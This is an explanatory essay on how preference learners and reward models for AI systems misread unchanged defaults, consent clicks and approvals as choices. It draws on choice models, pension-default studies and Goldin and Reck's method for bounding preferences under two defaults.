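# Can preference learning trust choices made under defaults and consent fatigue?

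## What does a preference learner take a choice to mean?

Preference learning means inferring what a person wants from their choices, ratings or behaviour, so that a system can act on it. Recommender systems depend on it, and so does much of the training of chatbots and coding assistants. Since nobody can observe a want directly, the inference needs a theory of how wants produce choices, and most of the field uses one that statisticians and psychologists worked out in the 1950s. The theory works well for a person who looks at two replies and picks the better one, but less well for much of the evidence that AI systems now collect, such as settings people leave alone, consent boxes they click to get to something else, agent actions they approve with little scrutiny, and products they return to out of habit.

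GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, announced, for example, that from 24 April 2026 it would train its AI models on data from individual users of Copilot, its coding assistant, unless they opted out under "Privacy" in their account settings. The data would include their inputs, outputs and code snippets. According to GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), anyone who had already turned off an earlier data-collection setting kept that choice.

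Suppose an AI assistant manages a developer's accounts. The setting is on, and another service asks for the same kind of access to her code. Should the assistant agree on her behalf? The setting would be on whether she read the announcement and approved of it, missed it, or meant to visit the settings page and forgot.

Such settings are common. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) reports a study in which six leading US companies all fed user inputs back into their models, some with an opt-out and some without. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) told existing users of its chatbot Claude that they would have to make a selection on model training to keep using it after 8 October 2025. An "on" from that pop-up took at least one click, although Stanford CIS still described the policy as training by default.

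In the traditional economic view, the developer's choice to share shows that she wants to. This is revealed preference, the assumption that a person prefers the option they chose to the ones they passed over. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) says the assumption is attractive because it lets one infer from choices both what a person prefers and, as a single number, how much. The paper finds the same assumption in recommender systems, whose designers often presume that the item a user is most likely to engage with is the one the user finds most rewarding.

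*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes a method that would treat the developer's inaction as a choice. The learner first lists the options the person could have taken, including doing nothing, and then maps each option to its outcome. If someone switches off a robot they could have let run, the learner infers that they preferred stopping it to whatever it was about to do. If they let it run, the learner infers that they prefer that it run. The developer could switch sharing off or leave the setting alone. Leaving it alone leads to sharing, so the learner infers that she prefers sharing. Jeon and colleagues warn that the learner may get an implicit set of options wrong, because nobody observes it.

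### From a frequency to a utility difference

People do not choose the same way every time, so the standard model deals in probabilities. Give each option c a utility u(c), a number for how much the person values it. The probability of choosing c is then proportional to exp(b × u(c)):

P(c) = exp(b × u(c)) / [sum of exp(b × u) over all the options]

The parameter b, often called the rationality parameter, sets how closely choices follow utility. At b = 0 the person picks at random, and as b grows towards infinity the person always picks the best option. The formula goes by several names, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists: the Boltzmann distribution, the multinomial logit model and, for choices between two options, the Bradley-Terry model. With two options it reduces to

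P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b × (u(A) − u(B))))

A learner runs this backwards. It sees how often people choose A and solves for the difference in utility:

u(A) − u(B) = (1/b) × ln(share choosing A / share choosing B)

If b = 1 and people split evenly between the options, the utility difference is ln 1 = 0. If 75% choose A, the odds are three to one and the difference is ln 3, or about 1.1. At 90% it is about 2.2, and at 99% about 4.6. Setting b = 2 halves each difference, because the choices determine only the product of b and the difference. Modellers usually set b by convention and interpret the utilities on that scale.

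A reward model also works this way. It is trained on human judgements or behaviour to score outputs, and another model is then trained to produce outputs that score highly. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or a video game and asked which was better. They trained a neural network to score the clips so that the two-option formula, applied to the scores, assigned high probability to the contractors' answers, while a second network learned to behave in ways that scored well. The paper compares the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) still presents the Bradley-Terry version as the canonical way to build a reward model for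 language models.

Their contractors could also say that two clips were equally good or that they could not compare them, and the pairs they could not compare were left out of the training data. A privacy setting gives users no similar way to indicate that they never looked at it.

### What the model takes for granted

One assumption is that the person considered the options. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, illustrate its failure with a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she notices only its flashy wrapping. A learner that assumes she also considered a cheaper, fuller packet will infer that she likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts. In one of their simulations, a person demonstrated a route across a grid and considered only routes that ended at the goal, all of which crossed lava. The learner assumed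 she had also considered and rejected a lava-free route, and its beliefs about her ended up badly wrong. Such mistakes are often harmless, and the median loss across their randomised trials was zero. The worst results came when the person had missed the best option and also had options that the learner did not know about. In those cases, the learner's beliefs could move towards the opposite of the truth.

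Interfaces give people many opportunities to choose without considering the options. A default is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) says that most people don't change the default, for reasons ranging from the effort of switching to a belief that the default is a recommendation. Consent fatigue is a decline in attention after many consent requests, which leads people to click without considering the request. A dark pattern is an interface design that hides or misdescribes alternatives, or makes them harder to choose, to steer people towards a choice that serves the designer. *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025) tests preselected answers, visual emphasis and extra steps for choosing one of the options.

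The other large assumption is that errors are random. One way to derive the formula is to suppose that a person adds a random disturbance to each option's utility and picks the option with the higher total. The disturbances follow the same distribution for every option, so they favour none. A default, however, moves everyone it affects toward the same option.

Treating an unchanged default as a choice can reverse the preference a learner infers. Suppose 100 developers have data sharing on by default. Sixty never open the settings page. Of the forty who do, ten leave sharing on and thirty turn it off. A learner that counts all 100 computes a utility difference of ln(70/30), or 0.85, in favour of sharing. Counting only the forty who opened the page gives ln(10/30), or −1.1.

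Adding more randomness to the model does not fix this. Christiano and colleagues allowed for a 10% chance that a contractor answered uniformly at random. Applying that correction to the 70 developers raises the estimate from 0.85 to about 0.96, because it treats careless answers as evenly split between the two options, which would mean they had hidden part of a real preference for sharing. Changing b does not help either, because the difference has the same sign for any positive b.

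*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that overestimating b is particularly harmful to the inference, and that a noisy model with b fitted to the person can approximate many known systematic biases. This helps when a bias mostly adds noise to the evidence, but not in a two-way choice where the bias outweighs the preference. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) gives each comparison its own b, which is lower where a language model judges that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. That model was given a question, two answers and a choice. Such a judge could not distinguish the sixty developers who never looked from the ten who looked and stayed, because their records are identical.

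The Bradley-Terry model implies that adding an option can never raise another option's share of choices. In *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities*, De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues give an example in which 70% of people choose a trip to Paris and 30% choose a trip to London, both with free coffee. When a London trip without coffee is added, the share choosing London with coffee may rise to 40%. De Peuter and colleagues argue that stable preferences can produce such shifts when people compare options under uncertainty, though some researchers have taken the shifts as proof that people have no stable preferences. A choice model that De Peuter and colleagues built on this idea predicted people's choices among hotels better than Bradley-Terry did. On their account, the problem lies in how the standard model infers preferences from choices, and a better model can recover some of what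 it misses.

The standard model also assumes that everyone in the data has the same preferences. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) considers a population in which 70% mildly favour an option and 30% strongly oppose it. If the mild preference is +1 and the strong one is −10, average utility is −2.3, yet slightly more than half of all choices go to the option, so the learner gives it a positive score. Data sharing could easily follow this pattern, since many users may barely care while a few have a client's code to protect.

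### The evidence at issue

Five kinds of behaviour come up again and again, and each can pass for a choice in the sense of the formula.

| What the person does | What the learner supposes the person passed over | How it can enter the system |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps a default | Changing the setting | As permission to use data, or as a stated preference |
| Clicks a consent | Refusing, or asking for details | As permission, and as a record that the person agreed |
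| Approves an agent's action | Blocking or correcting the action | As a positive example, or a rule that allows similar actions |
| Rates a reply | The opposite rating, or a rival reply | As a label for training a reward model |
| Returns to a product | Stopping, or using something else | As an engagement signal, which the system is trained to raise |

GitHub says it may collect several kinds of choices from Copilot users who have not opted out, including which outputs they accept or modify, their thumbs up and down, and their use of each feature. The opt-out default therefore determines whose other choices the models learn from.

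*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes a model in the code editor Cursor that suggests the programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing Tab. Acceptances and rejections determine the reward directly, without a separate reward model. In the simplified account given there, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. The model therefore learns to show a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is at least 25%.

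A rejection in such a system may mean only that the user did nothing. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* documents a similar set-up in an open-source editor plugin, where not pressing Tab within ten seconds, or making some other edit, counts as a rejection. Doing nothing counts against the suggestion there, but on GitHub's privacy page it leaves sharing on. The interface designer has decided which way the same behaviour counts.

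The signals for Cursor's coding agent, Composer, include whether its edits stay in the user's code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a higher reward means a better model "if our reward truly captures what users want". This condition is fair, but it can be read in at least three ways.

### Three meanings of "what people want"

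The first is what people would choose however the options were presented. This definition still defers to people's choices, as economists do, but excludes framing effects, which are changes in choices caused by how options are presented rather than by what they are. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, build on this idea by looking for the preferences of consistent choosers, people who would pick the same option whichever one was the default.

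The second is what people would endorse on informed reflection, and the third is what makes their lives go better. The philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguishes both from revealed preference in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), and all three can differ for the developer. Say she would share her data under either default because she wants better suggestions. In the first sense, she wants to share. But she also believes that her private repositories are exempt, when GitHub exempts them only "at rest", and the snippets that Copilot processes while she works in one can be used for training. If she would turn sharing off after learning this, she does not want it in the second sense. Whether sharing is good for her, the third sense, depends on how much the suggestions improve and whether anything confidential gets out.

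Each of these meanings has problems. Gabriel points out that people choose things that harm them, through ignorance, addiction or a strong preference for the present, and that people with few opportunities may learn to want little. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) makes the same point about clicks, which may neither benefit a person nor reflect their values. Removing the influence of defaults solves none of these problems, since even an addict can choose very consistently.

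Using informed preferences deals with the ignorance, but somebody has to decide what the person would want if rational and informed, and that correction goes beyond anything the learner observed. A well-informed person can also still want to hurt themselves or others. Well-being avoids that problem, and Gabriel thinks people agree fairly widely on its core elements, such as health, security, education and social relationships. But his list also includes autonomy, so an assistant that overrides the developer for her own good may damage something it is supposed to protect.

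The u in the choice formula is whatever number best explains the choices, so which of the three meanings it can have, if any, depends on the circumstances in which those choices were made. Horter and colleagues say they want to learn the preferences a person would express without the bias, which is close to the first meaning but leans towards the second. The first meaning is the least demanding and the only one a learner can test by changing the default and seeing whose choices change with it. If the developer's choice would follow the default, she has not expressed a want even in this first sense, and her setting gives little reason to infer a want in either of the other two.

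## Why do people stay with the default?

A setting left at its default may still reveal something about the developer, depending on why she left it alone. Economists and psychologists have proposed half a dozen reasons why people keep defaults. Changing a setting takes effort, and people may not notice it or may put off changing it. They may also take the default as advice, grow attached to what they already have, or not care either way. The record is the same in every case, even though someone who took the default as advice has in a sense chosen it and a procrastinator may have decided months ago to change it.

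Most of the good evidence comes from workplace pensions, where employers change defaults on known dates, and payroll records show what each employee did for years afterwards.

### How large the effect is

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets that compared opt-in with opt-out, covering 73,675 people. Making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average. For yes-or-no choices, the increase was about 27 percentage points.

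A gap of that size can reverse the preference a learner infers. Suppose 36.5% of people share their data under opt-in and 63.5% under opt-out. With b = 1, the choice formula gives the same people a utility difference of −0.55 under opt-in and +0.55 under opt-out.

The estimates vary widely around the average. Forty-six of the 58 were clearly positive, ten were indistinguishable from zero, and two were negative. Jachimowicz and colleagues attribute about 98% of the variation to real differences between studies and the rest to chance. In *The Limits of Defaults*, White (2021) notes that the estimates range from about −0.5 to 2 standard deviations, and cites a later policy study in which donation defaults did not increase donations. A learner therefore cannot simply subtract 27 points from the share of people who left a privacy setting on.

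Researchers also dispute whether the published studies can be trusted. Mertens and colleagues (2022) pooled several hundred estimates of the effects of nudges, which are changes in how a choice is presented that leave every option open. The average effect across all kinds of nudges was 0.43 standard deviations. Maier and colleagues replied the same year that journals had favoured positive results. After they corrected for this, the average fell to 0.04 and could have been zero. For the group of nudges that includes defaults, they found the evidence inconclusive.

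Publication bias probably inflates estimates for defaults less than for most nudges. Jachimowicz and colleagues tested for it and found that, if anything, large effects were missing from the literature. Filling in the missing studies raised their average effect to 0.80, though they warn that one of their tests can mislead when results vary this much. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) describes a comparison in which DellaVigna and Linos found that nudges run by government units had much smaller effects than those in academic papers. They attributed 60–70% of the difference to publication bias, but their comparison did not include defaults. Single large studies are better evidence for default effects, because the effects show up clearly in them without any pooling of results.

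*Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?* (Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani, 2018) reports one such study, a registered trial with Roshan, then Afghanistan's largest mobile operator. Roshan offered 949 employees a savings account that took a share of their monthly salary. An open lottery set each employee's starting contribution at 0% or 5% and decided whether Roshan would add nothing, 25% or 50% to what they saved over six months. Employees could switch to any rate from 0% to 10% by calling, texting, emailing or visiting the personnel department.

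After two months, employees who started at 5% were 40 percentage points more likely to be saving than those who started at zero. Among employees with no matching money, 1% of those who started at zero were saving, compared with 48% of those who started at 5%. Without the default, Roshan would have had to offer the 50% match to get as many people to save. Blumenstock and colleagues used the remaining months to find out why the default had this effect.

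### The effort of changing

The simplest explanation is that leaving a default costs something. Let V be the value a person places on an option and k the cost of leaving the default. She stays if

V(best option) − V(default) ≤ k

Staying therefore shows that she expects to gain no more than k by switching, while leaving shows that she expects to gain more than k. Suppose changing her data-sharing setting takes the developer time and bother that she values at $5. If sharing is on by default and she leaves it on, her objection to sharing, if she has one, is worth no more than $5 to her. If she turns it off, she objects by more than $5. A learner can draw a firmer conclusion when she leaves the default than when she stays with it.

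How much we can infer about people's preferences from their staying with a default depends on k, the cost of switching. *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (Choukhmane, 2025) models saving over a lifetime, using records from more than 100 US pension plans and a representative panel of British workers. The model fits the data if employees act as though each change of contribution rate cost them about $250, whereas earlier estimates ran to thousands of dollars. A draft of the same paper (Choukhmane, 2019) attributes the difference to employees catching up later. Many employees who are not enrolled automatically save little in their first year, which looks like a large loss of tax relief and employer contributions. But the median employee has caught up by the end of the third year, so the early inaction cost much less than it seemed to. A modeller who looks only at the first year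 needs an enormous k to explain the inaction, and would conclude that staying is almost no evidence of what people want.

Because switching takes effort, raising the default can make some employees save less. Suppose an employee wants to save 1% of her salary. With a default of 3% she may stay, since the gain from switching is too small to justify the trouble. If the default rises to 6%, the gain is large enough that she switches to 1%. In the *Online Appendix for Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, Choukhmane reports this pattern in 101 US plans that raised their default. An increase of three percentage points, for example from 3% to 6% of salary, reduced participation by about 1.7 points and raised the share of employees saving something, but less than the old default, by about 3.4 points. These people had looked content with the old default, but many had stayed only because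 it was close enough to what they wanted that switching wasn't worth the trouble.

Choukhmane's $250 covers paperwork, but also the effort of paying attention, taking advice and working out the best choice, along with anything that makes people put these off. Luco (2019), a study of how people choose pension funds, separates the effort of making a decision from the hassle of carrying it out. The distinction matters for preference learning because a person who stays with the default because of the hassle has a preference that her choice doesn't reveal, while someone who has never worked out what she wants may have no settled preference to infer.

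At Roshan, switching was very little hassle, so Blumenstock and colleagues tried reducing the effort of thinking. They had someone from the personnel department offer 469 employees a telephone consultation, including help working out what they would save at different rates. Nearly nine in ten did not change their rate. Of the 54 who did, 49 raised it, and 47 had asked for the calculations. This suggests that thinking was an obstacle, although employees chose whether to ask for help, and those already inclined to switch may have been more likely to ask.

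### Not noticing

If someone never notices a default, the fact that they kept it gives the learner no information about their preferences. This applies to the sixty developers in the earlier example who never opened the settings page. The obvious test is to draw people's attention to the setting without changing anything else, and see who changes it.

Blumenstock and colleagues sent a random group of 224 employees text messages stating their current savings rate and the number to call to change it. Six changed their rate. Survey calls about employees' finances prompted three changes among 441 people. The first payday, when the deduction appeared in employees' wages, prompted 22 changes among 943 people, and later paydays prompted almost none. The employees also understood their situation. Of the 295 who took part in a consultation, 285 already knew their contribution and matching rates.

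So inattention explains little of the effect at Roshan, but these employees had attended an hour-long training session and received a text message about their savings every payday. Few people get that much instruction about a privacy setting. The trial shows that default effects can persist when people are paying attention, but it doesn't show how much inattention contributes when nobody has pointed the setting out. The developer could run an equivalent experiment by sending a random half of users a plain message saying that sharing is on and how to turn it off.

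### Putting it off

A person can know about a default, want to change it and still be there a year later. Economists often explain this by present bias, a tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now. In the version that Blumenstock and colleagues use, switching has a benefit v, which comes later, and a cost c, which falls on the day one does it. Everything in the future is multiplied by β, a number below 1 for a present-biased person:

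- value of switching today = β × v − c
- value of switching later = β × v − β × c

If the benefit of switching is v = 10, the effort is c = 8 and present bias is β = 0.7, switching today is worth 7 − 8 = −1 and switching later is worth 7 − 5.6 = 1.4, so she decides to do it tomorrow. The calculation is the same tomorrow, and if she doesn't foresee this she may never switch, even though the benefit exceeds the effort by her own long-run judgment. With β = 1, she would have gained 2 by switching at once. The effort need not be large. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2022) model present-biased savers for whom the effort of leaving the default is vanishingly small.

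Procrastination is the worst case for a preference learner, because people can stay with a default they have said they plan to change. In *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2024) describe their 2001 survey at a large US employer, where 68% of employees thought they were saving too little and 24% planned to save more soon, but only 3% did. At Roshan, one employee who had started at 5% told the researchers he had been meaning to change his rate for six months.

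Blumenstock and colleagues measured present bias, β, by offering employees real payments at different dates. Strongly present-biased employees were 9 percentage points more likely to still be at the default than those at the other end of the range, a modest difference next to the default effect of 40 points. The researchers also randomly offered the consultation either at once or a week later. The delay attracted present-biased employees more than others, as the theory predicts, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed other traits to affect the response to the delay too.

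A better way to detect procrastination is to require an active choice, which has no default, so a person must pick something to continue. Beshears and colleagues studied a US employer that had required new staff to choose a pension contribution by a deadline and then switched to opt-in. In the third month of employment, participation was 28 percentage points higher under the active choice than under opt-in, which took two and a half years to reach the same level. A preference learner using third-month data from the opt-in scheme would have wrongly classed many people as unwilling to save, though they would have signed up if required to choose.

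Roshan's trial ended with an active choice too. The company stopped all matching payments and asked every employee whether to continue. Of the 161 employees who had started at zero with no match, only one had joined in the first two pay periods. When they had to answer, 34% chose to save. Some may have changed their minds over the six months, so procrastination may not explain the whole increase. Still, a learner would have been badly wrong to treat each of the 160 unchanged zeros as a refusal to save.

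### Taking the default as advice

People may keep a default because they think whoever set it knows best. An employee who has no idea how much to save might reasonably suppose that her employer's pension experts do. She then accepts the default because she wants to do whatever is sensible and trusts the experts to know what that is, so a model can learn little from her choice about the option itself. If the company that sets the default also trains the model on its customers' choices, the model may just learn the company's own opinion.

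One way to test whether people take the default as advice is to tell them it was picked at random. Roshan's lottery told people this from the start, and the effect was still 40 points. Employees also did not treat 5% as a recommended figure. Only 6 of 472 actively chose it, and most of those who opted in chose the maximum of 10%. So a default can have a large effect without being taken as advice, though advice can add to the effect. Jachimowicz and colleagues found larger effects in studies where the default seemed to convey a recommendation, although those studies may have differed in other ways.

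Advice also differs from the other causes because its influence should change with what people learn about its source. If the developer left sharing on because she assumed that GitHub had chosen the safer setting for her, learning that GitHub benefits from the data might change her mind. The same news would make no difference to someone who hadn't noticed the setting, unless it made her look.

### Attachment to what one has

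People may also stay because the default becomes their reference point. Most people dislike a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain, a tendency called loss aversion, and giving up the option they already have may feel like a loss. In that case the person does prefer to keep the default, and would complain if someone changed it. But she would have grown just as attached to the opposite setting if that had been the default. So she has no preference for sharing, if a preference means what someone would choose however the options were presented.

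Loss aversion and switching costs predict opposite effects from a higher pension default. If 6% of salary replaces 3% as the reference point, saving 4% or 5% no longer feels like a loss of take-home pay, so fewer people should end up at 0%, 1% or 2%. Choukhmane shows that the same holds if the default works as an anchor, pulling people's sense of the right amount towards it. In the 101 plans, more people ended up at those low rates, as switching costs would predict. This is good evidence that attachment to the default does not dominate in pensions, but it is a net change among thousands of employees, so some of them may still have been attached to the default.

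Newer work on investments supports the same conclusion. In *What Drives Investors' Portfolio Choices?*, Choukhmane and Tim de Silva (2026) study which funds employees actively choose when their pension plans have different default funds. They estimate that 94% of investors would want to hold some shares if taking part took no effort. By their estimates, friction equivalent to about $200 per adjustment can explain the low share ownership in retirement accounts without loss aversion.

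Other evidence is less clear. Blumenstock and colleagues could not rule out a form of loss aversion in which employees become attached to both their pay and their savings as soon as they learn their starting rate. In the meta-analysis, defaults had more influence when people saw them as the status quo. Attachment may well matter more for a product someone has used for months than for a percentage on a pension form.

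A default can also change what people want by giving them experience of it. When Roshan removed the default and asked everyone to choose afresh, 50% of the employees who had started at 5% without a match chose to save, compared with 34% of those who had started at zero. Across the whole trial, employees who had started at 5% were more likely to try to save each month and less likely to say they couldn't afford it. Choukhmane finds the opposite among British workers who changed jobs. Those whose last employer had enrolled them automatically were about 13 percentage points less likely to join the next employer's pension if they had to opt in. Choukhmane attributes this to the savings they already had, which reduced their need for new ones, though some may also have expected automatic enrolment to reach the new employer soon. Either way, people who make an active choice after living with a default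 express preferences that the default helped to form.

### Not caring

The last explanation is that the options are about equally good for the person. The learner can then take the acceptance at face value, as long as it treats it as a weak preference, and acting on it does that person no harm. But if the learner counts many such people as supporters of the default, it can overlook the few who strongly object.

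An indifferent person should switch for a small reward. Roshan offered some employees more than that, an extra 50% on whatever they saved, yet participation among them was still 29 points higher for those who had started at 5%. Without a match, the gap was 47 points, so some people who followed the default had fairly weak preferences. But it is hard to believe that all the rest were indifferent to such an offer.

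For a privacy setting, indifference is much more plausible. A designer can check for it by letting people answer that they don't mind, just as Christiano and colleagues let contractors comparing robot videos rate two clips as equal. Asking again later also helps, since people with no preference have little reason to give the same answer twice. Someone who has been putting off a decision should answer readily and give the same answer later.

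People stay with a default for a mix of reasons, and the mix changes with the default. In *Who is a Passive Saver Under Opt-in and Auto-Enrollment?*, Goda, Levy and colleagues linked pension records to a survey of employees' patience and financial knowledge, and found that different traits predict who follows the default under the two systems. The reasons a preference learner infers from opt-in choices may therefore not be the reasons people stay under opt-out. Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2015) compared several models of default effects in *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans*, and found that the best default, and how much good it does, depended on which model they assumed.

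### Acceptance can fade

All of this evidence depends on when the behaviour was measured. Choi and colleagues examined nine US firms that had introduced automatic pension saving between 2005 and 2011. Some firms began to enrol new staff by default, others raised the contribution rate each year unless the employee declined (automatic escalation), and some did both. The new rules applied only to people hired after a certain date, so the researchers could compare 62,430 employees hired in the following year with 55,937 hired in the year before.

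They estimated that the policies raised saving by an average of 2.6% of income when they extrapolated from the first year and assumed that 85% of employees would accept escalation, as an earlier study had reported. The figure fell to 0.6% when they tracked what employees actually did. Some of this drop doesn't reflect what employees wanted. Many left their jobs before they were entitled to keep their employer's contributions. Departing employees also took an average of 42% of their balances in cash, and firms could pay out balances below $1,000 without asking. But some of the drop came from employees' choices. Those hired under opt-in raised their contributions over time, which narrowed the gap, and fewer people than expected accepted escalation.

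In a larger group of 21 firms, 43% of employees accepted the first automatic increase, 36% the second and 29% the third. The earlier figure of 85% came from a study whose data mostly showed only whether people had opted out before the first increase was due. A learner that put these shares into the choice formula, again with b = 1, would get a utility difference of about +1.7 in favour of escalation from the early measurement, but −0.3, −0.6 and −0.9 from the three later ones.

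Those negative numbers also need careful interpretation. Choi and colleagues counted an employee as accepting only if her contribution rose by one percentage point on the scheduled date. At one firm, just 17% did so the first time, but many of the others were already saving at or above the level where automatic increases stop. Among those below it, 43% accepted. Some apparent refusals came from people who wanted to save more than they would have under the default.

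Acceptance doesn't fade everywhere, either. In plans run by Vanguard, a large US investment company, it was 63% after one year, 63% after two and 60% after three. Choi and colleagues suggest that employees in their own sample may have been more aware of each escalation date, so inattention may partly explain Vanguard's higher figures. In Britain, the minimum default contribution rose from 2% to 5% and then 8% of income without a significant rise in opt-outs. But employees who opted out also gave up more money, because the employer contribution had grown from 1% to 3% of income.

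The people who kept accepting increases may have been getting what they wanted. Employees hired before escalation was introduced raised their own contributions almost as quickly. Choi and colleagues take this to suggest that most of those who accepted would have done much the same unprompted. After five years, about half of the remaining employees at the firms that had only automatic enrolment had changed their rate at least twice since their fourth month. These employees look at their pensions at least sometimes, so a default they accept is fairly good evidence of what they want.

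Time alone does not produce evidence this good. At Roshan, 41% of employees had changed their rate after two months, and by then almost all switching had stopped. The consultation and the final active choice showed that many of the rest had not settled on what they wanted. In the US plans, by contrast, each increase in their pay deduction gave employees a new reason to decide. The developer's sharing setting gives the assistant better evidence of what she wants after a year than after a week, but only if something during the year made her look at it.

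## How much can be recovered from choices made under a default?

A preference learner can recover some information about what people want from choices made under a default, even without knowing why each person kept it. Goldin and Reck's method needs choices from two similar groups of people, each facing a different default. They use the comparison to infer the preferences of consistent choosers, who would pick the same option under either default, and to put limits on what everyone else could want.

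Goldin and Reck's running example is close to the developer's situation. An internet company wants to use its customers' data to target advertising. Suppose 40% of customers allow this under opt-in, when the company needs their permission first, and 65% allow it under opt-out, when it can go ahead unless they object. These figures are made up, but research on real privacy choices also finds that more people consent under opt-out.

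### Four assumptions

The method assumes that the default doesn't change what people want. Someone who picks hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer wants different things in different seasons, so the season affects more than how the options are presented. The assumption can still hold when a default makes one option harder to reach, as long as the default doesn't change how much the person wants to end up with that option.

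People must also face one default or the other as if at random, which a company can ensure by assigning the defaults randomly. Otherwise the gap between 40% and 65% might just reflect differences between the two groups of customers.

Goldin and Reck assume that people whose choices don't change with the default get what they prefer. Revealed preference analysis makes this assumption about everyone. Goldin and Reck weaken it as little as possible, since a person who picks sharing under one default and refuses it under the other can't be getting what she prefers both times.

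Finally, the default must pull everyone it affects in the same direction. This assumption fails if a customer shares her data only when sharing is off by default, perhaps because she distrusts whatever a company preselects.

### From two percentages to a preference

Let Y0 be the share of people who choose the option under opt-in, and Y1 the share who end up with it under opt-out. If the assumptions hold, there are only three kinds of customer: those who share under either default, those who refuse under either, and those who follow the default. Under opt-in, only the customers who would always share do so, so they make up Y0 of the population. Under opt-out, only those who would always refuse do so, and they make up 1 − Y1. Together these are the consistent choosers:

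share of people who are consistent = Y0 + 1 − Y1

share of consistent choosers who want the option = Y0 / (Y0 + 1 − Y1)

In the privacy example, 40% always share, 35% always refuse and the remaining 25% follow the default. So 75% of customers are consistent, and 53% of them (0.40/0.75) want to share.

The choices contain no information about what the other 25% want. The figure for all customers therefore lies between 40% (Y0), if none of them want to share, and 65% (Y1), if all of them do. Someone who believes that people who follow the default have no real preference can use the 53% figure for consistent choosers. Anyone else needs to know whether those people resemble the consistent choosers, which can't be determined from Y0 and Y1 alone.

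If some customers defy the default, the formula misclassifies them. Defiers go against the default whichever group they are placed in, so half of them look like people who always share and half look like people who always refuse. This pushes the result towards 50%. The true share among consistent choosers could then be anything from 53% to 100%. The limits for all customers become 5% and 100%, which are almost useless. A majority could even choose one option under each default when most people would prefer the other.

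The precision of the estimate also depends on how many people the company observes. *Online Appendix* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) gives a formula for the standard error, which measures how much the estimate is likely to vary by chance. With 1,000 customers under each default, the standard error of the 53% is about 1.4 percentage points, so the company could be fairly confident that a small majority of consistent choosers want to share. If the default were so strong that only 10% of customers were consistent, fewer choices would be informative, and the standard error for the same 53% would rise to about 5 points.

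### What one person's setting shows

A customer's choice is weaker evidence of her preference when she keeps a default than when she changes it. By these percentages, of every 65 customers who keep sharing on under opt-out, 40 would have shared anyway and 25 followed the default, so each has a 62% chance (40/65) of being a consistent sharer. Under opt-in, only 35 of every 60 who keep sharing off, or 58%, would refuse under either default.

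When people judge each other's preferences, they also tend to treat staying with a default as weaker evidence than an active choice. Earlier studies found that people think organ donors care more about donation in countries where donors have to sign up than in countries where everyone is a donor by default. Liu, McKenzie and Schachner (2025), in *When Default Options Explain Away Preferences*, tested whether this comes from causal reasoning, in which a choice is weaker evidence of a preference if there is another good explanation for it, such as following a recommendation.

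In one study, 120 American adults were told about children choosing between broccoli and chocolate at school, where parents had marked one of the snacks as a good choice. The adults rated each child's preference from 1, for liking broccoli a lot more, to 4, for liking chocolate a lot more. Children who took broccoli were rated 2.05 on average when the parents had picked broccoli and 1.43 when the parents had picked chocolate, a clearly stronger preference for broccoli in the second case. For children who took chocolate, the parents' pick made no significant difference, with averages of 3.87 and 3.84.

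Those last scores are so near the top of the scale that a difference could have been missed. Liu and colleagues repeated the study with a scale from −100 to 100 and got the same pattern. The parents' pick was closer to a recommendation than to a true default, though, since each child had to take a snack either way. The pattern also didn't fully hold for children aged seven and eight, who discounted the choice of chocolate when the parents had picked it, but not the choice of broccoli.

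The adults' judgements make sense in Goldin and Reck's terms. Most children like chocolate, so a child who accepts it probably wants it. Similarly, if 90% of customers shared their data under opt-in and 95% under opt-out, about 95% of those who left sharing on under opt-out would have shared under either default. Leaving a default alone can be good evidence of what someone wants, but to tell when it is, a learner needs to know how people choose under the other default.

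### Making it easier to refuse

Goldin and Reck suggest a way to learn about the preferences of some of the people who follow the default. A company changes something that affects how easily the default sways customers but not what they want. It might cut the number of forms needed to change the setting, or give people more time to decide. In experiments, researchers can instead make people more susceptible to the default, for example by having them memorise a ten-digit number first.

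Suppose the company simplifies its privacy controls, and 45% of customers now share under opt-in and 50% under opt-out. The consistent choosers have grown from 75% to 95% of customers, and the proportion of them who want to share has fallen from 53% to 47% (45/95). The fall comes from the 20% of customers who have become consistent. Customers who always share have risen from 40% to 45% of the total, so a quarter of the newly consistent customers (5 points of the 20) want to share.

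The limits for all customers are now 45% and 50%, so at most half of them want sharing. The small majority for sharing among the original consistent choosers was misleading, because the old controls had mostly put off customers who would rather have refused. A preference learner trained only on people who manage to change a setting could make the same mistake.

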